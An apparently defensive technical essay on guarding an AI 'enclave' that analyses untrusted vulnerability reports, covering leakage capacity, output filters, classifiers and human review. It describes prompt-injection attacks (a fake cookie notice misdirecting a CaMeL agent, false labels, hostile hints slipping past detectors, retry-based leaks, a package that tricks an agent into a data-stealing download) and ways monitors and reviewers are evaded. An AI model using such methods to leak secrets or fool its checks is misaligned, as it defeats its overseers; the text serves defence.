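Whether 3,600 bits a day is a small amount depends on the size of the secret. Leaking a ten-megabyte map of the network through the records would take about 61 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in 22 records. A narrow format therefore protects well against bulk theft but does little to protect passwords and keys, which should be kept out of the enclave.

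The calculation also assumes that only the fields vary. If each record includes the number of the report it describes, and the agent chooses the order in which the records leave, the order alone can carry about 2,000 more bits a day. The guard can prevent this by releasing the records in numerical order at set times.

Small leaks can add up when attempts are repeated. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, which tries again when a policy blocks an attempt. Whether the policy blocks it can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can keep causing retries can extract the whole secret. Designers should therefore limit how much information outputs can reveal per day as well as per answer. Garby and colleagues also criticise FIDES for letting small values through because their influence is bounded. On any given run, nobody can tell whether a particular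 "yes" is the harmless answer the designers intended or a leak.

An output's capacity limits how much secret information it can leak, but it is a poor guide to whether the output can be trusted. A single bit that marks a flawed server as unaffected can do more damage than a long, honest analysis.

### A permitted value can still be false

If an enclave may label a file only "hostile" or "benign", an injected model can still label a hostile file "benign", and the guard will pass the label because its form is valid. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study, reaches the same conclusion about dual LLM agents. An injection cannot add an action to the plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

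The attack tests that reported zero successes don't measure this problem. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against, and acknowledge that an attacker could still fill the fields with irrelevant information. Costa and colleagues set aside some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, partly because they changed only the agent's text and not its actions. That is reasonable in a test of whether an attacker can take over an agent's tools, but it leaves out most of what an attacker could do through an enclave, where the agent has no tools and produces only text.

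In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that a false answer from the quarantined model can misdirect an agent even when every step is in the approved plan. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The privileged model writes a plan with branches, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. The attacker draws a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reports a cookie notice, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues considered two cross-checks, comparing the answer with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and devised an attack on each.

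A format that lets the model report that it cannot answer can reduce the number of false values, because without that option even a model that has not been injected has to guess. *L3M* (2026) describes a quarantined reader that answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a bug report describes a particular kind of fault. The software treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". *SPA* (2026) tells its quarantined model to return an explicit failure value, where the format has one, if it cannot do the task. An injected model can still choose the wrong word, and it can overload the reviewers by answering "unclear" to everything.

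When several independent sources describe the same thing, a program outside the enclave can combine their answers. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median review score, so one hostile review among many has little effect. This fails if the attacker can write most of the reviews. It also can't be used for the many vulnerabilities that have only one report, so somebody has to compare the value with evidence the agent did not write.

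### The analysis that narrow formats lose

People want an agent to read foreign documents because it can explain what they mean, and a three-field record discards most of the explanation. It also limits the agent to reporting what its designers expected, so a report of a new kind of flaw is recorded as "other" even though it may be the most important report of the week. A good set of fields is also hard to find, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on one for bug fixing.

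Hu and colleagues measured how much a little free text helps an agent fix bugs. When nothing could pass from the agent that read the bug report to the agent that edited the code, the second agent fixed none of the bugs. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed 62.5%, slightly more than an undefended agent (61.2%). In the earlier test, which used a different selection of bugs, the agent fixed 45.0% with typed values.

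The short hints carried some risk. Hu and colleagues built an attack for this design, and it took over the agent that read the reports in every trial. Some of the hostile hints got past a detector, and the editing agent carried out the attacker's command in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). The attack never worked when they reran those 11 cases five times each, so chance played a large part. But an attacker who can keep submitting reports can keep trying until one works. They also found that longer hints increased both the number of bugs fixed and the success of attacks, and they offer no formal guarantee.

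A defence network can keep the analysis without letting it directly trigger any action. The enclave produces a record and a prose report, and the guard lets only the record reach a system that acts. The prose goes to analysts, endorsed only for reading, and never to another agent with tools. This is worth doing, but two risks remain. The prose can still leak secrets. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injected model copies private notes into an email reply, which the fixed plan then sends. An engineer who believes a false report may also type the harmful command by hand.

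For proposed actions, software outside the enclave should instead build the action from approved fields. To propose a firewall change, the agent chooses an action from a list, a server by number and a port. The reviewer sees "close port 8080 on server 14", and after approval a trusted program writes the command. The agent writes no script, so it cannot hide an extra line in one. If the list contains "close port" but not "open port", an injected model cannot propose opening a path through the firewall, however persuasive its report. It can still propose closing a port that the network needs, so the reviewer has to know what server 14 does.

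There is some evidence that rebuilding a tainted message is more practical than only blocking whatever looks wrong. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) compares a guard that only blocks with a system that also reconstructs what it can from the message. The two could be equally secure but differ substantially in how many tasks they completed safely. On AgentDojo, the rebuilding system safely completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks, and no attack succeeded.

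In the vulnerability enclave, rebuilding would suit the 20 daily configuration changes, as long as most are of a few familiar kinds. An engineer would have to write any unusual change from scratch. The 300 records are already in a narrow form. The 80 prose reports cannot be made much narrower without losing their purpose, and a program can establish less about them than about the other outputs.

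## Automated checks before a person looks

One of the 80 prose reports that the vulnerability enclave produces each day is a two-page assessment of a flaw in a mail server, which the agent has saved as a word-processor document. Before anyone reads it, the guard checks the file, removes anything a reader would not see on the page, and searches the text for secrets. It then releases the report, blocks it or refers it to a person. Programs do this faster and more consistently than people, who are very bad at some of it. But none of these steps tests whether the assessment is true.

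### What the rules require

Two entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describe this stage. Under AC-4(8), an organisation filters its information flows and decides whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine data after a filter failure. The filters can test a file's structure, such as its length and type, or its content, such as particular words and hidden data. Under AC-4(15), the organisation checks whatever crosses between security domains and blocks any "unsanctioned information" it finds. NIST's examples are malicious code, information unsuitable for release from the source network, and programs that could harm the destination, but not false advice.

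Both entries leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, including which filters to use and what counts as unsanctioned, so a poor filter could satisfy them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (June 2026) requires anyone who exports data by hand, for instance on a memory stick, to check it for unsuitable protective markings, the labels such as SECRET that show how sensitive a document is. Exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems also need a keyword check of all text and a check of digital signatures. Data that fails any check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it. If the export passes through a gateway or a cross domain solution, as an enclave's output would, the longer list of filters in the Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) also applies.

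The Australian rules also require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and sign any data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. This source can be a person or a service, provided the chief information security officer has approved it, so the rule does not guarantee that a person reads each export. In an enclave, it makes sense to run automated checks both before and after the reviewer reads the file. The earlier checks give the reviewer a clean file to read, and the later ones confirm that the file leaving is the one the reviewer signed.

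### Opening the file

The guard first identifies the file's real type from its opening bytes. It does not rely on the filename's ending, such as ".docx", because whoever saves the file can choose any ending. The guard then checks the whole file against the published specification for that type, because a malformed file may be an attack on the guard itself.

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to block anything they cannot inspect, which means decrypting encrypted files and unpacking archives before running the other checks. Unpacking needs its own limits on memory and disk space, because someone can build a small archive that expands until the filter stops working. A two-page report doesn't need encryption, archives or embedded files, so the guard can simply refuse them, along with anything over, say, 100 kilobytes.

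If trusted software in the enclave signs each output, the guard can also confirm that nobody changed the file in transit. It must check the signature before cleaning the file, because cleaning changes the contents and the signature will no longer match. The guard then signs the cleaned file, but neither signature is evidence that the report is honest.

### Removing what the page does not show

A word-processor document can contain comments, deleted passages, authors' names and the full data behind a chart that a reader may not see. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and can get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often.

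A guard can deal with hidden content by sanitising the file or by converting it. Sanitising removes or alters the risky parts, such as the small programs called macros, and leaves the rest alone. Converting changes the file type, for instance from PDF to plain text. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), rates sanitising as less secure than converting. The likely reason is that a sanitiser must be built to check every place where content can be hidden, while a converter carries over only what the new format can store. By the same logic, converting a Word document to PDF helps less than converting it to plain text, because a PDF can also contain hidden content.

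When people need the original format, a guard can use "content disarm and reconstruction". It takes the file apart, discards every element that does not conform to the specification, and builds a clean copy from the rest. NIST rates rebuilding data in a standard form as one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and large classes of data theft. A guard can convert the mail server report to plain text, though the report would lose some formatting and perhaps a diagram.

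### Two spreadsheets

Two British data breaches show that having people inspect a file does little good if its contents are not on the screen. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined both.

On 3 August 2023, someone asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) under freedom of information law how many officers and staff it had at each rank and grade. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice*, an employee took a spreadsheet that listed the whole workforce, worked out the totals on new worksheets, and then deleted every visible tab except the one with the answer. The original list was still in the file, but its tab had scrolled out of sight, and the only sign of it was three small dots beside the remaining tab.

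The head of workforce planning opened the file, checked that the visible figures were accurate and relevant, and passed it on. The official handling the request and the communications staff who approved the disclosure either did not notice the dots or did not know what they meant. On 8 August the file went onto a public website and stayed there for about two hours and 20 minutes. It gave the surnames, initials, ranks and posts of all 9,483 officers and staff. Six days later the PSNI said it was confident that dissident republicans had the list. The ICO fined the force £750,000, but would have fined it £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies.

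The three checks that followed the preparer's own added almost no protection, because everyone looked at the same tab. A fourth reviewer would probably have missed the workforce list too. The official had first tried to copy the table into a Word document and attached the spreadsheet only because the copying failed. Pasting the table as plain text would have left out the workforce list.

The other breach happened in February 2022, when an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a contact outside government. The official thought it held the names of 150 Afghans applying for relocation, but it held information on 18,714 applicants, the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The ICO's *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) identifies the root cause as hidden data that was not evident to the sender. Part of the data later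 appeared online. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) estimated that the UK would resettle up to 27,278 people affected by the breach, including family members.

Ministry of Defence staff had received warnings about hidden tabs before the Afghan data breach, according to the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*. In July 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the breach was "not simply an individual mistake but a foreseeable systemic failure" (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*).

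Simple automated checks would probably have stopped both files. The Australian Signals Directorate lists one such check, converting Excel spreadsheets to comma-separated values, a plain format that holds only one worksheet. A size limit would have been a useful second check on the Afghan file, which held about 125 times as many applicants as its sender thought. Unlike a warning, neither check depends on a busy official remembering it.

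Nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers in these cases, but a model compromised by prompt injection could hide a secret in the part of a document that reviewers don't see. The guard should therefore rebuild the report before the reviewer opens it.

### Markings

The guard next checks whether the destination may hold material with the report's protective marking. Some markings restrict the nationality of readers as well as setting the level of secrecy, so a report may be fit for one allied network but not for another.

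This check catches accidental mistakes, such as a SECRET appendix left on an unclassified report. It gives very little protection if the agent writes the marking, because an injected model can label a secret report "unclassified". NIST asks organisations to consider whether such labels are correct and how firmly they are attached to the data. In an enclave, trusted software should give every output the enclave's own marking, and only an authorised downgrade should lower it.

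### The dirty-word filter

For the vulnerability enclave, the dirty-word filter's list might start with classification markings and code names, then add server names and products from the sensitive inventory of what the network runs. Patterns can cover whole families of terms, such as every internal network address. The list itself needs protection because it collects the network's most sensitive terms in one place.

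Before matching, the filter usually converts the text to a standard form, for instance by making it all lowercase and removing extra spaces. The designers also have to choose whether to match a term only as a whole word or also inside longer words. If "Raven" is a code name, a whole-word filter misses "Raven2", while a filter that also matches inside longer words stops a report containing "ravenous".

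Common words cause more trouble. The operators of a network that runs the Microsoft Exchange mail server may want "Exchange" on the list. But security reports often discuss "key exchange", the process by which two computers agree on an encryption key, and the filter will stop those reports too. An older wording of AC-4(8), in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(8) Information Flow Enforcement*, suggests adding a list of clean words to reduce such false alarms. "Key exchange" could go on it. Somebody then has to maintain two lists, and a careless entry on the clean one lets secrets out.

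The filter also misses a great deal. "The mail system is two releases behind" reveals roughly as much as "Exchange" and a version number would, but contains neither. Harmful advice is even less likely to contain a listed term. "This repair can wait until next quarter" uses only ordinary words, and following it could leave a server open to attack for three months.

A prompt-injected model has even more ways to hide information, because free text can carry information that no word list will detect. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data within valid data, and that a guard handling complex files can only reduce how much gets out. It also says that dirty-word filtering alone will not stop someone deliberately trying to steal data.

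NIST's wording has moved away from word lists. Tenable's *Detection of Unsanctioned Information* preserves an earlier version of AC-4(15), whose two examples were malicious code and dirty words. The current version refers to information inappropriate for release, which describes the problem better but is much harder to turn into a program. Word lists are still worth having because they are inexpensive, anyone can read one and see what it will stop, and they catch the careless leaks that make up much of the everyday risk.

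### One real alarm in 68

Suppose the guard's filters together catch 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 3% of good ones. Those figures are invented, and they sound respectable. In the running example one output in 2,000 is bad, so for every 2,000 outputs the filters produce

0.90 × 1 = 0.9 true alarms, and 0.03 × 1,999 ≈ 60 false ones.

About one alarm in 68 is real. The rest are good outputs flagged by mistake, and they outnumber the real alarms because there are so many more good outputs than bad ones.

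At 400 outputs a day, this means 12 false alarms a day and a real one about every five and a half days. If each alarm takes ten minutes to clear, somebody spends two hours a day on them and sees about 4,400 a year, of which 66 are real.

A flagged output is about 30 times as likely to be bad as an average one, but the person clearing alarms still finds that releasing the output is nearly always right. Someone who released every flagged output unread would be correct more than 98% of the time and would cancel the filters' entire benefit. The users of SIGMA, the military message system that Landwehr described in 1981, fell into much the same habit with its confirmation requests.

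False alarms also tend to have the same few causes. After fifty false alarms over "key exchange", the reviewer assumes the next one has the same cause before opening the report, and will wrongly dismiss a report that does reveal something about the mail server.

Reducing the filters' false alarms helps the person clearing alarms far more than making the filters more sensitive, which barely helps.

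| Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | False alarms per 2,000 outputs | Alarms that are real | Bad outputs missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 60 | 1 in 68 | 7 |
| 99% | 3% | 60 | 1 in 62 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 6 | 1 in 8 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.3% | 6 | 1 in 10 | 22 |

The last row shows the likely result if an organisation simply deletes the noisiest words from its list. Each alarm is much more likely to be right, but three times as many bad outputs pass without one. To reduce false alarms without missing more bad outputs, the filter has to get better at telling good text from bad, which usually means taking some account of what the words mean.

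The 90% in these calculations is also uncertain. A filter that catches 18 of 20 bad outputs in a test could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. And if the test consisted of careless leaks, the result is weak evidence of how well the filter catches text that an attacker wrote to get through.

### Classifiers that judge meaning

A model-based classifier reads the report and returns a label or a score, such as 0.83 for "reveals what the network runs". It may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large language model with the release policy in its instructions. The designers set a threshold score above which the guard stops the report or refers it to a person. A lower threshold catches more bad reports but raises more false alarms, so the arithmetic above applies here too.

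A word list compares characters, whereas a language model has learned from a large amount of text which expressions appear in similar contexts. The model can therefore recognise "two releases behind" as a statement about a version and distinguish "key exchange" from Exchange, the mail server. It can reduce both the word list's misses and its false alarms. But nobody can tell by inspecting the model what it will stop, so the organisation has to test it again after every change.

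The information designers give a classifier limits what it can check. To recognise that a vague phrase identifies a particular server, it may need information about that server. It would then hold secrets and have to run on the more secret side of the guard. With only the report, neither a classifier nor a human reader can determine whether "Server 14 is not affected" is true. Giving the classifier the stranger's original document would let it check the summary for omissions, but would also expose it directly to the attacker's text.

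An injected agent can still influence the classifier indirectly, by putting text in the report that changes the classifier's answer. Some of the short hostile hints in the tests by Hu and colleagues got past a detector, and a two-page report gives an attacker far more text to work with.

The danger is greatest if the classifier and the agent are the same model, because text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Suppose the word list and the classifier each miss 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of bad outputs get past both, which is less than one of the year's 73. If they miss the same outputs, 10% get past both, or about seven.

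NIST recommends independent filters for each type of data, and defines independence as different code and supporting libraries running in separate processes. Its example is a pair of image filters from different vendors. Two language models from different companies would meet that definition, but they may share much of their training text and some weaknesses. A better test of independence is to run both on known bad outputs and count how many they both miss.

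Designers can limit the harm a fooled classifier does by giving it no tools and allowing its score only to stop a report or send it to a person, never to cancel another filter's alarm. A report that fools the classifier is then no closer to release than it would be without one. This protection is lost if the organisation skips human review of reports with low scores.

The same caution applies to tools for government classification work, such as those in the Pentagon's October 2026 pilot. A tool can agree with experienced officials on almost every ordinary document and still do badly in an enclave, because people who write ordinary documents are not usually trying to change its answer.

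### Release, block or refer

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a guard block files that are malicious or impossible to inspect, and quarantine files that are only suspicious until a person decides what to do with them. The guard should block a report with a broken signature and quarantine one containing "exchange". If no check flags the report, the guard can release it or pass it to release review, depending on the organisation's rules.

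NIST's other options, stripping and modifying, are risky for prose. Suppose the agent writes "The repair can wait unless the server runs Exchange", and the guard removes the clause with the listed word to protect a secret. The analysts receive only "The repair can wait", which is dangerous advice if the server runs Exchange, so a person should make cuts of this kind.

If a filter crashes, the guard should not treat the report as having passed. NIST distinguishes such errors from cases where a filter works properly and rejects the content, and it wants software to confirm that every filter finished without error. Otherwise, an injected model could try to get past the filters by writing files that crash them. The guard should also not tell the agent why it rejected a report. If it replied that the word "Exchange" had caused the rejection, an injected model could try to get around that check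 on its next attempt.

### An order that nothing can skip

These checks fail if a report can reach the exit without passing every one. Their order also matters. A dirty-word filter that runs before the guard unpacks an archive searches the wrong text, and a signature check that runs after the rebuild rejects everything.

Heckman and colleagues enforce the order with an "assured pipeline", in which each program can receive data only from the program before it and send data only to the one after. The operating system enforces these limits with integrity labels. In their guard, a message waiting to enter has one label, the middle buffers require two, and the outgoing queue requires three. The program that fills the outgoing queue can read from the middle buffer but not from the entrance, so it cannot pick up a message that skipped the middle step. Designers can add more stages in the same way,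 such as a signature check at the start.

The benefit is clearest when a program such as the dirty-word filter crashes. Nothing reaches the classifier, so the report stays where it is, and no other program has to notice the crash and stop the release. NIST makes a similar case for putting filters in a single line, arguing that parallel routes for one type of data create ways to bypass or omit a filter.

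A guard that checks labels depends on the security of the operating system it runs on. Heckman and colleagues argued in 2012 that most of the transfer guards then approved for US government use ran on systems too weak to withstand a skilled attacker. They worked for a company that offered a stronger system, and they based the claim on what they called a cursory examination. Their reasoning is still sound, because an attacker who controls the operating system can change the labels.

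People can also bypass the pipeline. NIST allows privileged administrators to switch filters on and off, which helps when a filter breaks but could be misused to rush a report out. The Australian Signals Directorate wants gateway duties divided so that no administrator can abuse the gateway alone. An analyst who finds the guard too slow may also carry the report out on a memory stick. The Australian rules for manual exports cover this route and require full verification of the transfer logs for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems at least monthly, so an unauthorised copy could still go unnoticed for four weeks.

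## Deciding what people review, and how much of it

After the automated checks, the guard needs a rule for which of the enclave's 400 daily outputs a person will read. NIST's AC-4(9), which assigns people the decisions a program can't make, has blanks where organisations specify which information flows people review and under what conditions. Human review may replace the automated filters or supplement them, and organisations may add it wherever they think it necessary.

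The entry sets no limit on how much one person may review or how quickly, so an organisation could send all 400 outputs to one tired reviewer and still comply. The meaning of "possible" is also unclear, because a program can always return some answer. In practice the organisation has to judge whether that answer is reliable enough, given the harm a wrong one would do.

### Routing by harm and reversibility

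A workable rule is to have a person review an output if a bad one could do serious harm that nobody could undo in time. A possible leak nearly always needs review, because nobody can take back a secret. There is often time to correct a false statement, because it does no damage until someone acts on it. An engineer can reverse a bad firewall change in a minute, but can't retrieve whatever an intruder copied while the port was open.

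*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents misusing the files on people's computers. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could recover. Failures of user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval did not show what the command would do.

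Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds every change the agent makes in a staging area, and the user reviews the net result at the end. It interrupts the user only for things that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 further tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it.

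For the vulnerability enclave, the routing might look like this.

| Output | Harm from a bad one | Can anyone undo it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A flawed server goes unrepaired | Yes, until an attacker finds the server | A program compares it with the server's own version record, and a person sees it only if they disagree or a filter flags it |
| Prose report | A leak, or bad advice to analysts | The advice, but not the leak | One reader |
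| Configuration change | An open path into the network, or a service cut off | The change, but not an intrusion | Two readers |

Trusted software should route each output by its form and destination, never by the agent's description of it, because a prompt-injected agent would describe everything as routine. Such an agent could also split one dangerous change into several that look harmless, so the software should add up the changes to each server over a day or a week before deciding who sees the next one.

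### When nobody answers

If the reviewer is unavailable, the output should stay in the enclave. A timer may alert another reviewer, but it should never release anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the software ends the process.

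When refusal is the default, a real warning about a flawed server can go unread. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending the enclave so many dull reports that the important one never reaches the front of the queue. An unanswered output should therefore stay in the queue, marked as unanswered, and the organisation should count these outputs every day. If the count rises, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer outputs.

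### Urgent requests

Some outputs can't wait for review, and NIST's catalogue allows for this. Under AC-4(3), the rules on information flow may change when a mission need becomes more urgent or the threat changes. AC-3(10), which covers access controls in general, provides for an audited override in cases such as a threat to human life. The organisation has to decide beforehand which conditions justify the override and who may use it.

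In an enclave, a claim of urgency may come from the attacker. An honest agent would write "Attackers are exploiting this flaw now" in a real emergency, but an injected agent would write the same thing to hurry the reviewer. So a claim from inside the enclave should at most move an output to the front of the queue, without shortening the review. This can still get an urgent change out much sooner, because a change that takes 20 minutes to review may otherwise wait several hours for its turn.

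Only someone outside the enclave should be able to invoke the override, and only with separate evidence, such as a warning from the software's maker or an alarm on the network itself. Engineers can also agree in advance on a few emergency actions, such as disconnecting a server, and take them on their own authority without waiting for the agent's analysis. The audit should check how often the override is used, because if a quarter of all changes arrive that way, it has become the normal route.

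### Five people a day

Suppose a prose report takes six minutes to review and a configuration change takes 20. These times are invented, and six minutes is not generous for two pages that may be trying to mislead. The daily work is then

80 × 6 + 20 × 20 = 880 minutes.

A second reader for every change adds 400 minutes, bringing the total to 1,280. Assuming each person can do five hours of careful review in a shift, with the rest spent on breaks, handovers and questions to colleagues, one reader per output requires three people. Adding the second reader for changes raises that to five.

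The filters add 90 minutes of work a day. At the 3% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, they flag nine of the 300 records each day, and each flagged record takes another ten minutes. Five reviewers can still manage, with 130 minutes left for records that disagree with a server's version record. But the enclave runs every day of the year. If each reviewer works about 220 days, the organisation needs to employ nine to have five working each day.

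Those five reviewers will hardly ever see a bad output. The enclave produces one every five days. Even if every one is in a report or change they read, each reviewer will see one about once in 25 working days, after approving around 500 good ones. Second readings make this slightly more frequent. If bad outputs are equally common in all three kinds, three-quarters of them are records, and each reviewer will see a bad report or change about once in 100 working days.

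Better filters make unflagged bad outputs even rarer. If the filters catch 90% of bad outputs, a reviewer meets an unflagged one only about once a year (250 working days), even on the favourable assumption. The filters are still worth having, but the organisation can't assume that its reviewers will catch that one output as reliably as they caught bad outputs in training, when they probably saw several an hour.

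### How attention declines

People watching for rare events get worse at spotting them the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, even a trained, motivated and experienced analyst can begin to get worse at spotting threats on a monitoring system in under 20 minutes. Twenty minutes is the time allowed for reviewing one configuration change or about three prose reports.

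The review also describes an attack based on this, called prevalence denial. The attacker floods the monitoring system with harmless signals until the analysts' attention drops, and only then attacks. An enclave that accepts vulnerability reports from anyone is easy to flood. The reports need only enough plausible detail for the agent to write something about each one, and they don't have to contain a prompt injection.

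The comparison isn't exact, because a network analyst may miss an alert that scrolls past, whereas a report stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. A reviewer can also take a break without missing anything. Short sessions with a change of task between them should therefore help with this problem, but they don't make bad outputs more common.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this "prevalence effect" in a 2005 experiment that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes. Volunteers with no special training looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed a significantly larger share of the tools than when half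 did, and they raised fewer false alarms.

This pattern suggests that the volunteers had changed their standard of evidence, which psychologists call a criterion shift. Someone who has looked at 200 harmless bags in a row needs stronger evidence to decide that the next odd shape is a weapon, and gives up the search sooner. This is usually sensible, but in a review queue it means that the reviewer assumes a doubtful sentence is harmless because the previous 500 were.

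Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists who screen for breast cancer at an urban hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all the cases read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session.

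In normal work the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, or 15 of the 50. In the session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, so at least those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to see cancer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But if that made them less careful, as one might expect when no patient's health was at stake, it would have made the drop in missed cancers smaller.

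Misses can be much more common when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. In the enclave's queue, between 0.05% and 0.2% of the reviewed reports and changes are bad. The players are not security reviewers and face no consequences for a miss, so I would not expect a trained reviewer to miss 73% of bad items just because they are rare. But nothing in the game's data suggests that the effect levels off at 1%.

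All of these people were searching pictures, while a reviewer reads text. In experiments with simulated email, attacks were also more likely to succeed when they made up a smaller share of the messages. But nobody has measured the effect in people reviewing an AI agent's reports, so its size there is a guess.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. Because paired searching failed, a second reader may not be worth 400 minutes a day, although two people who work separately may do better than two who share a screen.

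*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports a more hopeful result. Many misses in its experiment were hasty responses that people caught themselves when they could correct their last answer. A guard can easily offer the same chance by holding each approved output for a few minutes, during which the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This helps with slips, but not when the reviewer read the report carefully and believed it.

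### Approval as a habit

Reviewers can also stop looking altogether. Users of SIGMA, a military system, confirmed nearly every risky operation without thinking about it. Landwehr records that SIGMA won a competition against two rivals and went into use at the headquarters of the US Pacific Command. Its designers had followed the Bell and LaPadula rules and added a "trusted job" for necessary operations that broke them. SIGMA divided the work between software and user in much the same way as AC-4(9).

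Forty-five years later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave figures for this kind of habit. Claude Code had normally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic wanted to know how well this worked compared with auto mode, in which the classifier decides.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

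The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. A tester placed behind the classifier as a second check would therefore have caught about 5% of what it missed, and the other 110 commands would have passed both.

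Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, people refuse 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't measure safety. But it does show that the same users will read and push back when they get fewer requests and care about what they're deciding. A reviewer would probably do better with one proposal covering every change needed to repair a mail server than with nine separate commands.

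A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Reviewers on a defence network may not have a setting to turn off checks, but they can get the same result by clicking "approve" on everything.

There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to an enclave. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were working on test projects, where a mistake would not have harmed them, and their job was to write code rather than review it. Five people whose whole job is release review should do better.

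Another limitation is that the study presented the dangerous command without a hostile model arguing for it, which makes the reviewers' results look too good. An injected agent would give a reason for the command, probably a convincing one. It would also benefit from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself.

### Whether a classifier should replace the reviewer

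Anthropic concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as manual approval on every measure it tested, and made it the default on several plans. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package includes instructions to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks like an ordinary part of the job, but the program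 it runs steals the user's data. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which is also the purpose of an enclave.

A human reviewer might well approve that command too, so the example is a reason not to rely on either kind of approval. It also shows why the 89% figure for "clearly dangerous" commands may overstate the classifier's performance. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

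For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems an organisation depends on, Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves rather than rely on auto mode. A firewall change on a military network is in that category.

The study is good evidence that a classifier judges a long stream of small requests better than a busy person does, so an enclave should not use people for that work. It is weak evidence about how well an engineer reviews a single firewall change when they spend 20 minutes on it with the network's records open. An enclave can therefore use programs to check the 300 records and have people review the 20 changes.

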